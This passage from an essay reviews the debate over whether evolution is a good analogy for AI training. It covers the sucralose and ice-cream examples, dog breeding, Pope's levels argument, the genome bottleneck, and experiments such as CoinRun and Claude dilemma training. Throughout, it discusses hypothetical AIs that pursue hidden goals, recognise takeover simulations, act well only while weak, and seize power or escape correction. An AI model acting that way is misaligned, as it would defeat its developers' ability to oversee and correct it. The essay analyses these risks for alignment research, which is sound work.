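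About ten people at Inkhaven tried the bear fat snack, and six filled in a survey that asked them to rate it and ice cream out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a 10. Nobody rated the bear fat below 7, and both foods averaged 8.5.

Liu gave several reasons not to trust this result much. The six respondents had chosen to try bear fat and then stayed to fill in a survey. They may have enjoyed the novelty. They were comparing the bear fat they were tasting with ice cream they remembered, and the snack perhaps had fancier ingredients than that ice cream. An hour later Liu ate a mass-produced ice cream sandwich and thought it might be worse than the bear fat, but still much preferred the ice cream from a local shop.

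Yudkowsky suspected that some of his followers had claimed "superior taste" for something with no commercial success because they were so determined to prove him wrong. The Loop printed a mock advertisement for bear fat that shortened his comment to "Superior taste…success".

Six volunteers can't show that bear fat is as good as ice cream, but they make it plausible that the aliens predicted the right kind of food. The remaining error may be mostly about farming, since bears are dangerous, breed slowly, and have never been domesticated. But supply can't be the whole explanation, because lard and beef tallow are easy to get and no shop sells tubs of either with honey and salt.

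One commenter thought that cream and plant sugar were a fairly easy guess. Farmers keep herbivores because they are cheaper to feed, and cream is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat because its fat is already dispersed in water. Another reader thought this was too easy in hindsight, and asked for an equally good prediction about some part of the evolved world that the commenter didn't already know. That was a fair test, but the commenter didn't attempt it and argued instead that nobody needs to predict so far ahead. A driver who can see ten feet through fog needs to be able to stop within ten feet, and doesn't need to know about the rocks at the bottom of a distant cliff. Similarly, people had thousands of years between the first livestock and widespread ice cream in which to notice where their tastes were leading.

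This seems to be the best reply to the parable, but it assumes that the driver can always stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers will eventually face an AI they can no longer correct, so they would need to know about the cliff before then.

The tasting also raises the possibility that people like bear fat with honey at least as much as ice cream, and eat ice cream only because cows are easier to keep. That would reverse the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares expect from an AI, which is to look predictable while it has few options and become strange when it can get whatever it wants. The lack of options would have produced the surprising food, and greater power would bring people back to what the aliens predicted. The commenter who noticed this still expected the book's argument to hold in the long run, because people who could engineer any food and alter their own taste buds would probably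 choose something much odder than either food.

### Could a theory of detectors have predicted it?

Falk Lieder disputed that ice cream and sucralose were unpredictable in a January 2026 comment on a repost of Hanson's review. He argues that any creature with limited brainpower needs ways to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding energy. Such a detector checks only a few features, and not very precisely. Selection makes it more precise only for the distinctions that mattered to the creature's ancestors. So we should expect something new with the right features to set it off even when the creature has achieved nothing.

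This works well for sucralose. Ancestral humans had little need to distinguish sugar from an intensely sweet substance that provides no energy, so an observer could have predicted that such a substance would please them. Sex with contraception fits too. Ice cream fits less well because it does contain sugar and fat, so a detector that responds to it as a source of energy is correct.

Lieder concludes that people should be able to predict many similar failures in AI systems by examining the data or simulated environments used to train them. Developers could then prevent some failures and make others less severe. Regulators could keep AI systems away from the inputs most likely to mislead them, much as governments ban addictive drugs that imitate the brain's own signals.

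Erich Grunewald replied that the theory handles the simple cases but not the peacock's tail, poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism or philosophy. He allowed that the theory might show that failures are very likely without showing which ones to expect, but doubted that this would help someone trying to build a safer system much. In the same discussion, Lieder acknowledged that he had been responding to Hanson's paraphrase rather than the book.

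Lieder agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there is a mismatch, and even gives a reason to expect one. They disagree about whether anyone can foresee what kind it will be. Lieder's method starts from a known detector and a known purpose, and biologists can supply both for the sense of taste. It is much less clear what detector to start from for monasticism, and developers looking at a new model's billions of parameters may be no better able to identify one.

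The method could be useful even if it misses some wants, since each correct guess gives developers something specific to test for. But Grunewald's list suggests that many guesses might be missing, and the book's argument requires only one dangerous want to go undetected. The comparison with drug laws is the least helpful, since such laws work only on people the authorities can control.

### Does sucralose serve fitness?

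*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, written by someone with a background in social science and national security, accepts that sucralose would be hard to predict from first principles but argues that it brings people closer to evolution's goal. If evolution was aiming at anything, the review argues, it was aiming at reproduction, not at eating calories. In rich countries with plenty of food, the craving for sweetness leads people to overeat and become obese, which harms their health and fertility. Sucralose satisfies the craving without the calories, so the review calls it a kind of patch that people designed.

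The review has no figures on whether people who use sweeteners end up healthier or have more children, so this is only a plausible guess. But it exposes a gap in the example, because energy was itself a proxy for fitness. Sucralose separates sweetness from energy, but where food is plentiful, consuming it need not reduce a person's fitness. Contraception is better evidence of a mismatch that reduces fitness, because it directly lowers the number of births.

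So sucralose shows that a want can outlast its purpose, but not whether the result will be good or bad for whoever did the training. People didn't invent or adopt sweeteners in order to have more descendants. If the reviewer is right, people's wish to be slim or healthy happened to favor reproductive fitness too, and developers would need some reason to expect an AI's wants to coincide with theirs in the same way.

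The reviewer also points out that nobody wants unlimited sucralose. People don't eat so much of it that they starve or give up on having children, because they want many other things and these wants compete. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book that an AI with a mixture of preferences would keep wanting more matter or energy if just one of those preferences could always be satisfied slightly better with a little more. The reviewer doesn't find this convincing, and gives the example of the mosquitoes in their back yard. The reviewer would happily kill them all and knows which pesticides would do it, but doesn't spray because that would also kill the butterflies and fireflies.

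Competing desires can hold a powerful creature back. But these mosquitoes are alive only because the reviewer happens to like butterflies and has no spray that kills mosquitoes without killing butterflies too. The reviewer grants that a superintelligence might develop one.

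## Does AI training resemble natural selection?

After the book came out in September 2025, the philosopher Will MacAskill posted a review on X that gave the analogy a limited role. He thought it gave a layperson the gist of AI training and showed that a mind in new circumstances need not do what its training aimed at. But he didn't think it could tell anyone how hard alignment is. Evolution wasn't, in any meaningful sense, trying to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to produce AIs that behave well in them. He added that developers can:

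- watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones they design to provoke bad behaviour
- shape an individual mind in fine detail, where evolution could only pick among randomly varied genomes
- use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what happens inside a network
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded intensely

MacAskill objected to the book's near-certainty, but he wasn't arguing that AI is safe. He has put the existential risk from AI at somewhere between 1 and 10%.

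Jeremy Gillen, who writes on AI alignment, answered that MacAskill had left out most of the argument. He read the analogy as showing only that the relationship between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. In his view, the book reaches its strong conclusion by adding premises about complications that stay hidden or are hard to fix. Gillen also took the analogy to be about a single run of gradient descent without human intervention, while the differences MacAskill cited mostly concern the whole process in which people test a model and change its training. He allowed that testing and interpretability might reveal complications and that finer shaping might fix them, but he thought the odd behaviour of existing chatbots showed that current techniques did neither well enough.

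One commenter replied that the book never separates a single training run from the whole development process, so it was unfair to hold MacAskill to the distinction. Gillen didn't remember the book explaining the connection either. He thought general readers could work out that if odd goals are hard to detect and repairs often fail to carry over, examining and adjusting a model won't help enough.

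Gillen seems right about the argument's structure, but his defence limits what the analogy can show. If the analogy leaves out human intervention, it provides no evidence about how well intervention works, and most of the book's pessimism depends on intervention failing.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues for that failure without appealing to evolution. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2025), he accepts that engineers have many tools evolution lacked, but thinks they are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that happen to balance out to good performance in training, and that existing models show signs of this. He adds that companies' fixes seem to hide problems without removing their causes, so a model that behaves well in English may misbehave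 when a user switches to Portuguese.

This version is easier to check because every step is about AI. The claim about repairs is the most open to dispute. One commenter offered flattery as another example. The commenter said that the Chinese company Moonshot had done best at reducing it, apparently by relying on checkable tasks and the model's own critiques instead of human ratings. If that is what happened, the example partly counts against Bensinger, because changing the source of the reward is a much deeper fix than hiding the symptom.

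### Breeding as a closer comparison

In his 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, because people can deliberately shape the training. He preferred the analogy of animal breeding. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the range of things people now do. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought, it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

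A LessWrong essay from about January 2026 compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as developers choose the text a model reads and the tasks it practises. It makes more sense to judge dogs by whether they get on with people, which they mostly do, than by whether they maximize their fitness. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Unprovoked attacks on people come mostly from breeds that people selected for aggression.

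The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, since it might replace humanity with ideal owners who loved it and played with it more than any human could. As in the sucralose example, dogs may be attached to something that humans provide, and something else might provide more of it. The essay answers that breeders raising dogs' intelligence would also have time to work on the dogs' goals, and could stop often to check.

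The essay also compares breeding with childhood, the analogy Turner prefers. Breeders and developers choose what to reward, but nobody chooses what a child's brain finds rewarding, and bullying, cheating and lying can all feel good. On this point, breeding is the closer match to AI training.

### What evolution left unsupervised

Pope's account of human reward in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* explains why this choice matters so much. He divides any learning system into levels.

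| Level | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for how to learn | Genome | Training code |
| What the learner has stored | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Use of it in the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

Natural selection works almost entirely on the top level. It built the brain's reward circuitry, and each person then learned over a lifetime from whatever activated that circuitry. Evolution never corrected a misplaced reward or supplied better experiences during that lifetime. Pope compares this to steering a plane to a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. Gradient descent, by contrast, works on the middle level, where the values are.

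Pope therefore argues that modern people are new learners who grew up in the modern environment, not ancestral people who moved into it. An AI that behaved well in training and badly afterwards would be a single learner facing two sets of situations, and Pope expects less difference in behavior there than between two learners with different upbringings.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies this to the sudden break that Yudkowsky described in point 15. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. For most of history, nearly all of that learning died with the learner. Once culture let people pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge could build up roughly 100,000 times faster than through evolution alone. Pope argues that developers would have to choose a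 plainly dangerous design to get a similar break for the same reasons. They would have to build an inner learner whose objective does not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

In a separate discussion, one commenter proposed matching the levels differently. Evolution would correspond to the field of AI research, which revises its methods from one model to the next, and a human lifetime would correspond to a training run. The gap between fitness and human wants would then correspond to the gap between what designers intend and what their model wants. This answers the objection about levels but not the one about supervision, because developers can stop a training run halfway and change the rewards, while evolution could not do this partway through a person's life.

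The advantage lasts only as long as people actually supervise. Pope thinks AI progress could still speed up sharply once AIs contribute to AI research or look for their own training data, though he expects developers could experiment on both as they emerge. If AIs trained other AIs on AI-written data faster than anyone could read it, the developers' position would look much more like evolution's.

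### Options that nobody can test

A commenter on Gillen's post argued that the breeding analogy leaves out the most dangerous step, when an AI goes from chatbot to superintelligence. The AI then gets a vastly larger set of options, some of them outside human control, and these will almost certainly include better ways to satisfy its preferences. A breeder can't test for this, just as you can't find out how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy by staging it, because they wouldn't believe it was real.

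Bensinger makes a similar point about a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the ruler may learn little about what the general would do when he could stage a coup by testing him while he can't. This is a good reply to the essay on dogs, since no dog has ever been able to replace its owner. It works less well if the ruler can also read the general's thoughts and see whether he is planning a coup. Bensinger thinks companies are unlikely to be able to read an AI's thoughts reliably if they race ahead. He adds that a general trained out of such thoughts while he was weak might return to them when he was strong.

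MIRI's direct answer to Christiano came late and informally. A critic on LessWrong asked for one after finding nothing about selective breeding in the book's supplement to chapter 4. A MIRI staff member replied with a personal view, noting that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen it. Selection made tigers bright orange, which works as camouflage because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, but it put no pressure on how tigers look to animals with better colour vision. The staff member argued that developers similarly shape an AI only along the dimensions they know to check. In this view, developers are also worse placed than dog breeders, who start from a familiar animal and still produced pugs and bulldogs that have trouble breathing, because nobody knows what is going on inside a large network.

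Another commenter pointed out that the tiger's camouflage works. Taken at face value, the example suggests that developers will get everything they select for, plus some oddities that may not matter. The pug is a more worrying example because its breathing trouble is a harmful side effect, although any breeder can hear it.

The critic's own, more technical objection was to the staff member's argument that countless different kinds of mind could pass the same tests. The critic replied that neural networks favour simple solutions and that many different parameter settings compute nearly the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Against this, the critic cited Draxler and colleagues (2018), who found continuous paths between separately trained networks along which performance stays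 good. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on different data represent things so similarly that one network can use another's representations without extra training.

A second MIRI employee replied that a predictable result can still be bad, because the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one developers hoped for. The critic agreed, and thought the hard part was knowing which data would lead to good behaviour. That problem still differs from the one in the book. If the outcome depends on the data in regular ways, researchers can study those regularities in weak models before anyone builds a dangerous one.

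### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, makes several of MacAskill's objections and adds a few others. One is that evolution selected for fitness and never for an explicit belief that fitness matters. Strong enough pressure for the belief would presumably have produced it. Harms replies that the same is true of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, because the reward depends on what the model does, not on what it believes. Bentham's Bulldog explained to him that the point was about the people in the process, who try to work out whether a model is really aligned, which makes the objection another version of the breeding argument.

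Bentham's Bulldog also expects that if trainers punish attempts to seize power heavily enough, they will get an AI that doesn't try to seize power. Harms answers that trainers can punish only what a model does in training. He doubts that companies run takeover simulations, and thinks cleverer models will recognize them anyway. He also isn't reassured that lessons from training might carry over to new settings. If a model that learns to respect human life in conversation still respects it when controlling a robot, he argues, then a model that learns how useful extra time and computing power are may also keep wanting more of both.

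A third objection is that reinforcement learning has produced agents that almost always behave well in training, while animals don't consistently maximize their fitness even in the environments that shaped them. Harms considers this comparison unfair because animals live in far messier environments than most AI agents do.

Harms accepts that AI training has "a real intelligent designer that can check, anticipate, and adapt", and that this is an important difference, but he doubts it will be enough. His example is a human mind that runs on a computer and has edited itself to want only accounting work. He says that almost none of a language model's training deals with how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives dealt with condoms. The parallel is loose, because our ancestors had no idea of a condom, while a language model has read plenty of fiction and philosophy about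 uploaded minds. Its developers can also ask it today how it would treat the accountant, though they can't be sure that it would act on its answer.

### The information bottleneck

Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how much information they can put into a mind. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome is around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. All the information natural selection accumulated about building a brain had to fit in the genome, and it accumulated at a handful of bits per generation.

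Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, without an intermediary like the genome. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than 1,000 times the size of the human genome, although a parameter may hold less than two bytes of useful information.

Yudkowsky dismissed this difference in 2022. On a podcast in 2023, he used it himself, saying that gradient descent would do "a weirder thing" because natural selection's narrower bottleneck leads it to simpler solutions. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares call it the most important difference they know of between the two optimizers and argue that it makes friendliness less likely.

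Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human ancestors needed to look honest and friendly before they were clever enough to judge when lying was safe. A genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, so the simpler solution was for people to really care about honesty and their friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour in an AI that doesn't care about anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore expect a different result even if an AI trained in a perfect copy of the ancestral environment. They add that most evolved animals didn't turn out like humans in this respect either, and give the example of lions, which routinely kill other lions' cubs.

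Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The essay on dogs points out that no genome could hold a concept as complex as what people want from a companion species, but a language model can explain it at length. Pope similarly argues that selection couldn't attach a desire to the concept of fitness because nobody had that concept, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it. He also questions whether natural selection favours simplicity more than gradient descent does. If both methods trained the same kind of network, he wouldn't expect either to find simpler functions, and gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simple ones.

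The supplement's argument is also in tension with its own example of squirrels, which hoard by instinct because a concept of winter would have taken far more machinery. The narrow bottleneck is therefore part of the reason evolved creatures pursue proxies, and a wider one removes some of that reason. But a wider bottleneck also leaves room for a model to store good manners separately from any concern for people. The amount of information an optimizer can store doesn't determine which information it will store, and the essay on dogs grants that a model may understand its developers' intentions without adopting them.

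### Evidence from AI systems

Some critics think the effort spent on analogies is misplaced. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory and long parables instead of evidence. The semi-outsider review says that the comparison with evolution "may obfuscate more than it reveals". Collier's hostile review, *More Was Possible*, faults the book for examples that don't quite make sense, but never discusses the evolution analogy.

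Better evidence for the analogy's main point was available. *IABIED Book Review*, which sets out arguments on both sides, says the book should have included experiments such as one from 2022 with the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. This shows inner misalignment in an actual AI system, without relying on a comparison to evolution. It is also the kind of misalignment that MacAskill expects developers to catch, because the researchers exposed it just by moving the coin.

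Experiments on language models come closer to the disputed question, which is whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then put the model itself into fictional dilemmas, where it almost never misbehaved. Models also behaved better after training on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

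That last result is what Yudkowsky would predict, since rewarding the right behaviour in a narrow set of cases produced it in those cases and little more. The other results favour his critics. What the model learned from giving advice carried over to the quite different situation of facing temptation, perhaps because the model already had the concepts it needed. Squirrels could not have learned to hoard this way. Still, the dilemmas were fictional, and none of the models had a real chance to escape human control.

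Such success does not seem typical, either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Unlike natural selection, Anthropic's researchers can notice these failures and try something else.
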